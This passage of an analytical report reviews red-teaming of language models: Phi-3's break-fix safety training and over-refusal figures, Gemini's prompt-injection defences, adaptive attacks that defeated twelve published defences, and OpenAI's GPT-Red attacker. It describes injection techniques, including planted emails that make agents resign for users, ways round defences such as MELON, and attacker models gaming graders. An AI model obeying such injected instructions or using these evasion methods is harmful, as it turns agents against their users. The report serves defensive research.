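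That correlation doesn't prove that robustness and reconstruction must go together. The membership leak Song and colleagues found came from the gap between a network's robustness on its training pictures and on new ones, which developers can narrow. If reconstruction depends on robustness itself, narrowing that gap would not help, and reconstruction would be harder to prevent than the membership leak. Smith and colleagues ask whether any practical defence can reduce reconstruction without a corresponding loss of robustness, but they do not have an example of one.

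## Microsoft's Phi-3 models: several rounds of red teaming and retraining

The automatic cycle used on image classifiers depends on an exact rule for what an attacker may change. Nobody can write such a rule for a chatbot, because a harmful request can take any form that language allows. When Microsoft prepared its Phi-3 language models for release in 2024, people ran several rounds of the cycle themselves, with help from software. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes the work. The report gave the "break-fix" cycle its name in language-model safety, and it is the example behind Microsoft's Lesson 8.

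The three original Phi-3 models, now of historical interest, had 3.8 billion (mini), 7 billion (small) and 14 billion (medium) parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The smallest could run on a phone. Anyone could download the models, so Microsoft couldn't rely on a filter around them or on patching copies later. It had to build as much safety as it could into the models themselves.

### Five stages and four attackers

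The developers began each round by preparing safety data. They took public collections of requests and answers, had GPT-4 rewrite some of the answers, and added their own examples aimed at weaknesses the red team had reported. They then mixed this data with general material for post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The model learned to imitate good answers and, from pairs of answers, to prefer the better one. Next, the developers measured candidate versions on automated tests, and the red team, which worked independently of the developers, attacked the best candidates. Finally, Microsoft listed weaknesses from the tests and attacks and used the list to shape the data for the next round.

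The developers could repeat training and measurement many times before the red team saw a model. This saved the testers time, but which versions they got to attack depended on automated test results.

The red team simulated low-skilled and intermediate attackers, each using either single messages or whole conversations. The low-skilled attacker asked directly for harmful content. GPT-4 played this attacker in conversations, which was an early and simple use of the kind of automated attacker that companies later trained. The intermediate attacker used publicly known jailbreaks or disguised requests with a simple code. Testers played this attacker by hand in conversations, for example by starting with innocent questions and gradually escalating. Microsoft's PyRIT program sent many of the prompts and scored the answers, and people checked the scores.

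Haider and colleagues chose which attackers to simulate based on the most common ways users might get harmful content. They did not simulate an expert who studies one particular model and builds an attack for it. This choice is reasonable for an ordinary chatbot, but less so for a model that a skilled attacker can download and probe in private without time limits. However, the red team took its categories of harm from company policy, not from the training data, so its tests could cover topics that the developers had not trained on.

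### A 75% fall on familiar prompts

After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average to a set of the red team's prompts. Haider and colleagues take this as evidence that the cycle works. They warn that the rates of harmful responses behind this figure are higher than ordinary users would see, because the testers wrote the prompts to provoke harm.

The figure is weak evidence for the break-fix cycle. The red team's findings had shaped the training data, and the report doesn't say whether the developers kept the test prompts, or similar ones, out of that data. It also gives no results on held-out attacks. A model that had learned to refuse those prompts and little else could have shown the same fall.

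The comparison also started from models with no safety training, so the 75% includes whatever one ordinary round on public data would have achieved. Haider and colleagues write that repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round typically can, which is the claim that matters most to anyone deciding whether to copy their approach. But they don't report results by round, or even the number of rounds, and the published figure would be the same if the first round had produced nearly all the improvement.

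The developers' chart groups results by subject, such as violence or sexual content, rather than by attack strategy, so harmful responses could fall sharply in every subject even if some attacks had become more effective. The developers checked that safety training had not reduced the general quality of the models' writing, but they report no test of whether any attack had become more effective.

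### Refusing harmless requests

The report is more informative about over-refusal, which it measures with a public test called XSTest. The test has 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that the safe prompts contain alarming words and have unsafe counterparts, so a model can't do well by reacting to vocabulary. For example, a model should tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, but should not tell someone how to kill a neighbour.

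The last column of the table comes from a different test, in which GPT-4 held conversations with each model and tried to get it to break its rules. The column shows the share of cases with any harmful content, however mild.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Some harm under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% | 10.7% |
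| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Phi-2 (earlier Microsoft model) | 1.5% | 0.4% | 15.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% | 13.0% |

Phi-3-small refused 35 more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium did, and also 35 more of the harmless ones. That is not necessarily a fair trade, since most users of a real assistant ask for nothing harmful. But those users would be refused far less often than these figures suggest, because XSTest's safe prompts were chosen to sound dangerous.

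Haider and colleagues see a trade-off across all seven models: those that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. This holds for models at the extremes, such as Phi-2 and Mistral, which refused almost nothing of either kind. But models that refused similar numbers of harmful prompts could differ widely on harmless ones. Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium but only six of the 250 harmless ones, compared with 31 for Phi-3-medium. The report describes Llama 3 as slightly better than Phi-3-medium, which understates the difference.

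According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the larger Phi-3 models used the same safety datasets as Phi-3-mini, with slightly more samples. Yet one model became almost too cautious, while another still answered a fifth of the harmful prompts. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the middle model refused most, and the safety data apparently doesn't either. A developer therefore can't assume that a fix tested on one model will work the same way on another in the same family.

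XSTest scores from each round could have shown whether over-refusal grew with retraining. The report gives only the final scores, so it documents over-refusal in the finished models but not which round of training caused it.

### Attacks that still worked

The jailbreak results are less encouraging than the 75% figure. The three Phi-3 models did only 18% to 29% better than Phi-2 under jailbreak, even though Phi-2 refused almost nothing on XSTest. This comparison is rough because Phi-2 is a different and smaller model. The gap was much wider when GPT-4 asked for harmful content without trying to get round the rules. In that test, which counted only more serious harm, the rate was 2.9% for Phi-2 and 0.3% to 1.0% for Phi-3. The cycle therefore seems to have worked best against direct requests. These figures may slightly overstate Phi-3's safety, because the developers used the same tests to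 choose between candidate models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that the larger Phi-3 models followed instructions better and thought this might make them easier to jailbreak. The table does not show this, since the smallest of the three models had the highest rate.

In August 2024 Microsoft announced Phi-3.5-MoE, a larger model that works in many languages. Fluent speakers attacked it by hand in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. It usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks in all four, although, as Bullwinkel and colleagues report, its safety training had been in English only. This is the best evidence in the whole case that the training taught something more general than a list of bad prompts. The transfer was uneven, though. On an automated test with about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, the model refused 88% in German but 66% in Chinese. (A rival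 model, Mistral-Nemo, had a similar gap, so the Chinese prompts may be partly to blame.)

The testers then tried role-play over several turns and got sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language, including English. The red team had tested conversations that gradually lead a model astray from the start, and Phi-3.5-MoE had gone through the same process as the earlier models. Most likely, training stopped some conversational attacks but missed this one. But Haider and colleagues give no success rate for the role-play and no result for the same attack before safety training, so it is unclear whether training made the attack harder, made it easier or had no effect.

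### How Microsoft has tested its fixes since

Microsoft used the same method for Phi-4. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a two-week exercise in which the red team found several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with further rounds of training. The team also used an automatic search to produce strings of characters for attacking Phi-3-medium, and found that they did not work on Phi-4. However, an attacker with a copy of Phi-4 would run the search on Phi-4 itself, and the report has no result for that. Many inventors of image defences made the same mistake of not testing their defences with attacks designed specifically against them.

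Progress is easier to see in the smaller Phi-4-Mini. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes the model's safety method as almost identical to Phi-3's. On XSTest, Phi-4-Mini refused 93.5% of harmful prompts, up from 87% for Phi-3.5-mini, while refusals of harmless prompts stayed high, at about 21%.

The same report compares responses to harmful requests with and without known jailbreaks attached. For Phi-3.5-mini, the jailbreaks raised the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 7.5%. For Phi-4-Mini, they lowered it from 3.75% to 1.25%, apparently because the newer model recognised them and became more careful. This helps against attacks already in circulation, but a new jailbreak may not trigger the same caution. Phi-4-Multimodal, a related model that also accepts images and speech, performed similarly on this test. However, the red team found that it was more likely to misbehave when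 testers manipulated the context or used persuasion, with persuasion working mostly in French and Italian. Like Phi-3.5-MoE, it resisted familiar jailbreaks better than it resisted persuasion.

By 2026, Microsoft's developers were training against unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal together, a sensible response to the XSTest results. Microsoft AI (2026) called balancing safety and helpfulness a key technical challenge in building MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model it red-teamed throughout development. The company's announcement, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes both errors as defects that the same training process corrects.

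The red team has also grown. It carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, compared with just over 80 in all the years to October 2024. Microsoft has also set up an alliance with 18 universities for outside red teaming. Schell's experience suggests that these new attackers may be more useful than extra operations by the existing team.

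RAMPART, a free tool for testing AI agents that Microsoft released in May 2026, most directly addresses the weaknesses of the Phi-3 retest. According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), engineers turn each red-team finding into a test that reruns whenever they change the product, and they check the fix against variants of the original attack. So far the tool mostly covers indirect prompt injection. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the red team, says in CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft's new red team combo AI agents* (2026) that it cut the time needed to reproduce a flaw, find variants, patch and retest from a week to hours.

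Testing variants of a prompt is worth the effort. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), a study of GPT-4-series models, found that overall refusal rates above 94% could hide failures when testers slightly changed a prompt that the model had refused. RAMPART can also run each test several times, and Microsoft's example of a passing standard is safe behaviour in at least 80% of runs. An attacker with ten independent tries would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once against an agent that only just met that standard, so a team guarding anything valuable should require a much higher rate. Microsoft's announcement doesn't give the number of fixes that have failed against variants, which would show whether its fixes generalise.

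Old attacks and their variants can still miss a weakness that a fix has created elsewhere. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence*, a guide for companies that run AI agents, recommends adding new attack techniques to the tests and comparing the results with earlier ones. If an agent passed everything at launch but fails new tests after a model update, the guide treats it as having become less secure. That doesn't follow, because the old version might have failed the new tests too. To find out, the team would have to keep the old version and run the new attacks on both.

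## Google's Gemini: defences tested by attackers who adapt to them

Most of Microsoft's published results for its Phi models come from attacks that existed before the fix. Google tested its Gemini models harder, by letting attackers adapt their attacks to each defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how well several defences that a company might reasonably have relied on held up.

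### Stealing a secret by email

Gemini can use software tools, for example to read a user's email and calendar or to send a message. In the test scenario, the model can see the user's private information. The attacker hides an instruction in an email or calendar entry, and the attack succeeds if the model sends that information out.

The attacker has not seen the user's conversation with the model, so an injection written for one conversation is of little use. Google therefore tests each injection on a varied set of conversations, according to its *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. Google's programs write versions of the malicious email, try them on the model and revise them based on its responses. The company makes these attacks as strong as it can, because the failure of a weak attack reveals little about the system.

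Without added defences, at least one attack in every setting succeeded against Gemini more than 70% of the time, and it cost under $10. An injection that works across many conversations also works on many people, so a scammer who spends $10 developing one and emails it to 1,000 users pays one cent per target. At that price, defenders are a long way from Microsoft's goal of making attacks cost more than they bring in.

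Shi and colleagues then tested eight defences, four of which change the prompt. Spotlighting, for instance, uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Warning adds a caution. The other four are guard classifiers. The researchers attacked each defence first with injections developed without knowledge of it, then with injections adapted to it.

None of the eight defences made the adaptive attacks more successful than they were with no defence. This is weaker evidence against displacement than it sounds, because attacks on the undefended model already succeeded 97% to 100% of the time in the same scenario. A defence that made the model easier to hijack could hardly have raised that figure. Testing for this kind of harm requires attacks that often fail against the undefended model.

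### Training Gemini 2.5 to ignore injections

Google also changed the model itself. It used its automated attacks to generate injections in a large set of realistic scenarios, then trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore the injections and answer the user's original request. Google DeepMind (2025) calls this "model hardening" and reports that it did not significantly affect performance on normal tasks.

Training reduced the success rate of a fixed set of injections from 92% to 18%, but an adaptive attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time against the hardened model. The training was too narrow to give much protection against attackers who could write new injections, and testing only with fixed ones would have made it look far more effective than it was.

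Google DeepMind's public summary says that the training lets the model "innately understand" how to handle malicious content that changes during an adaptive attack. This is hard to accept, because the trained model failed 19 times in 20 against such an attack.

Adding Warning to the hardened model cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. Perhaps the training had taught the model what to do about a suspicious instruction and the warning prompted it to do so, though the figures alone can't establish that.

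The 6.2% figure is encouraging, but it comes from one kind of attack. The next question is whether it would hold against a different attacker, and several of the same researchers soon helped to test something close to that.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at least six of whom had worked on the Gemini report. It also included Carlini and Tramèr, who had helped break the image defences of 2018 and 2020. Most of the 12 defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the team achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

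The team used four kinds of attacker. One followed gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do. This works poorly on text because a prompt is made of separate words and can't change by tiny amounts, and the team used it on only one defence. Another attacker was a language model that wrote attacks, received the responses and a score, and had five attempts per session to improve. The team ran 32 sessions for each case and retrained the model on the results. It also gave the model the section of each defence's paper that explained how the defence worked.

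The attack they used most against injection defences was a search modelled on evolution. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received a selection of earlier injections with their results and wrote eight new ones. A second model graded how close each came to success on a scale of 1 to 10. The program stored the promising ones, showed some of them to the first model, and repeated the process, with a limit of 800 queries to the system under attack. The grades could guide the search before any injection succeeded, which a plain record of success or failure could not do.

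The fourth kind of attacker was human. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows the search attack's results against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks come from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an AI agent does office work, such as handling messages and travel bookings, while an attacker tries to redirect it with an injection. The static attack is a fixed template supplied with the benchmark. "Tries" is the median number of queries before the first success, excluding cases where the search never succeeded.

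| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

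Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model keeps following it. PromptGuard, Protect AI, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are guard classifiers. MELON compares two runs of the same agent.

The first row tests Google's hardening, since Gemini 2.5 Pro belongs to the generation that Google had trained against injections. The search succeeded in every case, usually within a couple of dozen attempts. The next two rows come closest to checking the 6.2% result, because they also combine a hardened model with a change to the prompt. Those combinations failed 99% and 95% of the time. That is a good reason not to rely on the 6.2% figure when building a product, though it doesn't refute the figure, because the defences were worded differently and the attacker's goals were different. In AgentDojo, those goals include taking unwanted actions as well as stealing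 data.

Static attack success rates are a poor guide to adaptive ones. MELON and PIGuard both blocked every template attack, yet adaptive attacks beat one of them 89% of the time and the other 71%. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the target, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so anyone using only that test would have found nothing to repair. The adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence.

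PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed. Protect AI did the same damage for less protection. A company would be giving up almost half of what its assistant can do to stop fewer than a third of the attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that even this much protection would remain if somebody tuned the filters to block fewer legitimate inputs. (Shi and colleagues measured the costs of their own defences on the older Gemini 1.5, so these figures are the more useful guide to Gemini 2.5.)

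Changes to the prompt barely reduced Gemini's usefulness but did little to improve its security. Nasr and colleagues conclude that such defences add no robustness, which slightly overstates their own data. With GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. The test had 80 cases, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of cases. However, the researchers say that results varied considerably between runs of the search, so a second run might have narrowed the gap.

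### How the attacks got round the defences

MELON best illustrates what adapting to a defence means. It runs the agent normally and records its actions. It then runs the agent again, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the email rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

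MELON works as long as an injection has the same effect in both runs. With Meta's Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because some injections happened to work only in the real run. When the team gave the attacking model a full description of the defence, whose design its inventors had already published, it soon wrote injections that behaved differently when the agent was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

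Data Sentinel, another of the 12, gives a separate model a secret word to repeat while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat it, the text has presumably taken control. Its developers had trained it against attacks that adapted to it, and reported that it missed almost none. In the new test, the attacking model did badly until, partway through training, it found a few examples that partly worked. It then improved quickly. The final attacks did not interfere with the secret word, but redefined the task in terms that seemed to belong to the original one. The defended model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended one.

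The defences based on training failed in a way that resembles Gemini's hardening. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections. The training reduced the static attack's success from 35% to 5%, but the adaptive attack's only from 100% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, which gained real protection only when the training kept generating fresh attacks against the current network. (OpenAI later built GPT-Red, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other.)

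As a group, the human competitors did better than the search program. Nasr and colleagues compared them on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in each of the 29. This way of counting favours the humans, since hundreds of people might attempt a task that the program attempted once. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. A team that can afford only one kind of attacker would therefore lose less by choosing the program than one would expect from the group's 100% success rate, though it would certainly miss some attacks.

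### Higher success rates with a defence switched on

For five of the defences in the competition, people attacked the same task with the defence on and off, on six models or settings each, which gives 30 comparisons. Oddly, a larger share of the submitted attacks succeeded with the defence on in 17 of them. The share was smaller in ten and the same in three.

Some of the increases were large. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with spotlighting and from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard. On a version of Flash that reasons before it answers, it rose from 12.8% to 32.5% with Protect AI. MELON was the exception among the five defences, reducing the rate in five of its six comparisons, including from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

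Taken at face value, the results suggest that these defences helped the attackers. That is hard to believe for PromptGuard and Protect AI, because they are filters and have no obvious way of making the model more likely to follow instructions in an email that gets through.

The way the competition was run is a likelier explanation. The rate is the number of successful submissions divided by all submissions, and the organisers paid $200 for the shortest working injection in each challenge. Anyone who found a working injection would have kept submitting shorter versions, many of which would also have worked, so a few persistent competitors could have changed the rate a lot. Participants did not know which challenges had a defence, so they had no reason to try harder on those, but there was no guarantee that defended and undefended challenges received equal numbers of attempts from equally skilled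 people.

Spotlighting and sandwiching are harder to rule out as sources of new weaknesses, because they change the model's input and could in principle change which instructions it follows. To test this, a team would have to send the same injections to the system with and without each defence and count those that worked only with the defence in place. The competition's rates can't isolate this effect because they also reflect who took part.

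### What Nasr and colleagues ask of a test

Nasr and colleagues want researchers to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, changes strategy to beat it, and has plenty of computing power. The first assumption goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. A defence that relies on a secret design fails once somebody publishes, leaks or guesses it.

They regard surviving an automated attack as necessary but not sufficient, and they warn developers against optimising for these particular attacks. A company that trained its model until the evolutionary search failed would have another fixed test, though one that takes more computation to run. They also recommend that people who design defences spend time trying to break them by hand and make them easy for others to attack. Companies should tell their human testers which defences are in place, which the team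 did not do in its own competition.

Automatic scoring needs checking too. In one experiment, the attacking model earned high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to repeat it. Those scores were of little use in judging the defence, so the researchers verified the successful attacks by hand. A careless team could make the opposite mistake and take credit for a fix that had only disrupted its automatic scoring.

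### How many attempts a real attacker gets

Defenders' strongest reply is that these tests give the attacker too many advantages. Shi and colleagues point out that their tests assume unlimited attempts and nobody watching for suspicious activity, and that the public version of Gemini has further safeguards. The search used by Nasr and colleagues could see the target's responses. Against filters, it also received the filter's verdict and confidence score, though an ordinary scammer wouldn't get the score. The human competitors could also watch the agent's reasoning and actions.

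Nasr and colleagues asked whether anyone with ample resources could break a defence, and deliberately did not measure how hard it was. Microsoft's red team would say that the difficulty is what matters. The number of tries an attack needs is a rough measure of difficulty, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the increase was modest. The median was 13 with no defence, 46 with PIGuard and 30 or fewer with every other defence. These medians exclude failed searches, so they understate the effect of the better defences. Still, limiting attempts on a victim's account would not prevent 46 tries, because a scammer can open his own account and send the emails to himself until one works.

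Attacks needed even more tries when defences were combined. The search broke plain Llama 3.3 in every case, after a median of 14 tries. The median was 37 for Meta SecAlign, the hardened version. With PIGuard in front of it, the median rose to 93 and the search failed in 36% of cases. The extra tries would matter to an attacker who pays someone to write each email, but hardly to one who runs a program. Adding PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 73% to 38%.

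The choice of model mattered more than any defence in parts of the human competition. On one task with no added defence, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.5% against GPT-5 Mini on its low reasoning setting. If attempts were independent, an attacker limited to 20 would almost certainly succeed at least once against Gemini 2.5 Flash and would have about a 10% chance against GPT-5 Mini. Limiting attempts therefore helps much only when the model already resists most attacks.

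In June 2025, Google listed five layers of defence that it had built into its products around the hardened Gemini 2.5 models. Classifiers look for injections, and "security thought reinforcement" reminds the model of its task. The software also removes suspicious links and potentially dangerous formatting, asks the user to confirm certain actions, and notifies users about attacks it has dealt with. Google argues that these layers force attackers to use methods that require more resources or are easier to detect.

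In the tests, adaptive attacks beat defences of the same kinds as the first two layers. The confirmation step is more likely to be a real obstacle, because even when an injection succeeds against the model, a person must still approve the action. But it helps only with actions that require confirmation, and only if users read what they are approving.

By April 2026, Google was describing defence against indirect prompt injection as permanent work. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", since the models, the ways people use them and the content they read keep changing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, lists monitoring after launch and action against abusive accounts among the model's safeguards. The 2025 tests included neither.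 The report's adversarial robustness tests cover jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks and at chemical and biological harm, so they concern misuse by the user rather than instructions hidden in a stranger's email.

Nasr and colleagues did not test their search attack on "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. In these systems, the model chooses its actions from the user's request alone, before it reads any email, so an injection cannot add a step. The 12 broken defences are therefore not a fair sample of a developer's options, since they exclude systems that restrict what an email can make the assistant do, however persuasive it is.

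The restriction also rules out useful work. A user may ask the assistant to follow the instructions in a colleague's email, but the assistant can't plan those actions before reading the email. Nasr and colleagues say that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. They suggest testing the designs on tasks where the right action partly depends on what the assistant reads, because an injection could still do harm there.

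## OpenAI's GPT-Red: an attacker and a defender trained against each other

Adversarial training protected image classifiers because it kept generating new attacks against the current network. OpenAI has tried to do the same for language models, with a second language model as the attacker. OpenAI first described the approach in December 2025, when it updated the AI agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

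### The Atlas update

The Atlas agent can read web pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's internal automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections that worked on the agent, and *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email, treats the instruction as genuine and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

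OpenAI had trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Before committing to an injection, the attacker could send a draft to a simulator, which returned the browser agent's predicted reasoning and actions in full. The attacker could then revise the draft and try again. It learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI hides the agent's raw reasoning from users, so its attacker could see more than a scammer can. The company hoped this advantage would help it find attacks before scammers did.

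The developers retrained the agent, giving priority to attacks it was failing to resist, and released the new version to all Atlas users. They also strengthened the safeguards around the model. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped.

When it presented the update, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It said it aimed to keep making attacks harder. It advised users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need, to read confirmation requests carefully and to avoid giving it very broad instructions.

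### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. A training round starts with an ordinary task for an agent, such as summarising email or repairing a program. Partway through, the training software pauses the agent and gives GPT-Red one piece of what the agent is about to read, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page, a file or the output of a software tool. GPT-Red can change only that piece. Its goal might be to make the agent upload a file of passwords to an outside server.

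Before it submits an attack, GPT-Red can test drafts on the defending model through a query tool. It can also write a short program that sends many variants at once and counts the responses. In one session, it worked out a secret four-digit PIN by narrowing the possibilities over successive queries.

The agent then continues with the altered text. GPT-Red earns a reward if the agent follows the injected instruction, and the defender earns one if it ignores that instruction and completes the user's task. Requiring the defender to finish the task discourages over-refusal, because a defender rewarded only for resisting could learn to stop work whenever anything looked odd. Training then adjusts both models, so each faces a slightly better opponent in the next round. This method is called self-play, and programs have also used it to learn chess and Go.

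A model trained for rewards will also learn to cheat for them, so OpenAI checks that each attack is valid. An injection counts only if GPT-Red stayed within the text it was allowed to edit. If it replaces an image, the new image must still contain the facts that the user's task requires. GPT-Red also trains on jailbreaks, where it tries to steer a user's conversation towards forbidden help and a grader scores how harmful the answer is. The software rejects jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden material and merely ask for something like a translation, as well as those that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

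OpenAI's attacking models still found loopholes in the grading. In one exercise, the defender was told not to output symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. A defender trained on enough cases like this might learn to avoid Chinese, which would make it less useful without making it safer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes later changes to the grading that removed ambiguities and made it harder to exploit.

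In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied group of models. An early version trained against nine defenders learned to look for each one's weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it did for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. GPT-Red specializes in hijacking other models, so it would be valuable to a thief. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that the company keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that attackers can't use it.

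### Progress or going round in circles

OpenAI studied the self-play loop in a smaller experiment. The defender had to obey instructions from a high-priority source, and the attacker wrote a lower-priority message meant to make the defender violate them. The attacker's success rate rose when it discovered a strategy, dipped when the defender learned to resist, and rose again when the attacker found another. The attacker began with crude strategies, such as announcing that earlier instructions no longer applied, and developed more elaborate ones only later in training.

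This pattern could come from real progress or from two models repeating the same strategies. Suppose the defender learned to resist strategy B but lost its resistance to strategy A in the process. The attacker would return to A, the defender would regain its resistance to A and lose its resistance to B, and each switch would produce another rise and dip. The defender would be no safer at the end, much as Apple's browser engine was no safer after developers accidentally undid an old fix.

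Two other measurements suggest that this didn't happen, at least not on a large scale. The defender's resistance to attacks it hadn't been trained on rose almost steadily. It also rose faster, and ended higher, than when OpenAI trained the defender against attackers that did not learn, even when those attackers could query it.

OpenAI also saved copies of both models during training and tested attackers from one stage against defenders from another. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every defender, and the early attackers did poorly. This suggests that not many old weaknesses returned, since the early attackers should otherwise have regained some of their success against late defenders.

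That comparison shows that the attacker kept its old skills, but it is weaker evidence that the defender kept its old protections. It uses overall success rates, which can hide the return of a single weakness. A stricter test would replay each old strategy separately against every later defender.

### GPT-Red against people and a vending machine

To test GPT-Red on unfamiliar tasks, OpenAI recreated scenarios from a public competition in indirect prompt injection (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026). Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran the competition with several AI developers and government institutes. Entrants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that no model resisted them all.

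OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, people as a group had beaten the search program, so neither people nor programs always do better. OpenAI's researchers add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

OpenAI also tried GPT-5.5 as the attacker, with no special training. Without the query tool, it did about as well as the human attackers, and with the tool it did much better. Anyone can send queries to a public model, so an outsider could get part of GPT-Red's advantage from an ordinary model and a short program, though a company can watch for accounts that behave this way.

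GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then sent the real agent a message with details forged to look as if it came from a trusted administrator. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and was testing new safeguards when it published the results. The test shows that GPT-Red's attacks work outside the training environment, at least when it can practise on a close copy of the target.

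### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI had trained its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its accounts differ). It used the finished GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. The table gives the main results, and its first two rows are for Sol, the most capable version. A direct injection is a message in the conversation itself meant to override higher-priority instructions, such as the operator's.

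| Test | Source of the attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 99.95% |
| Indirect injections in scenarios like the competition's | GPT-Red | 96.2% |
| Injections that imitate the model's reasoning | An earlier OpenAI attacker | 95.9% |
| Held-out attacks and tasks | OpenAI's attackers | 50% to 89% |
| Attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed | People | 100% |

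The held-out tests are the most demanding of these. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and all the advanced coding tasks. On the test where GPT-5.6 did worst, nearly half the attacks succeeded. Some of the failures come from mislabelled or ambiguous cases, which OpenAI acknowledges would prevent any model from scoring 100%.

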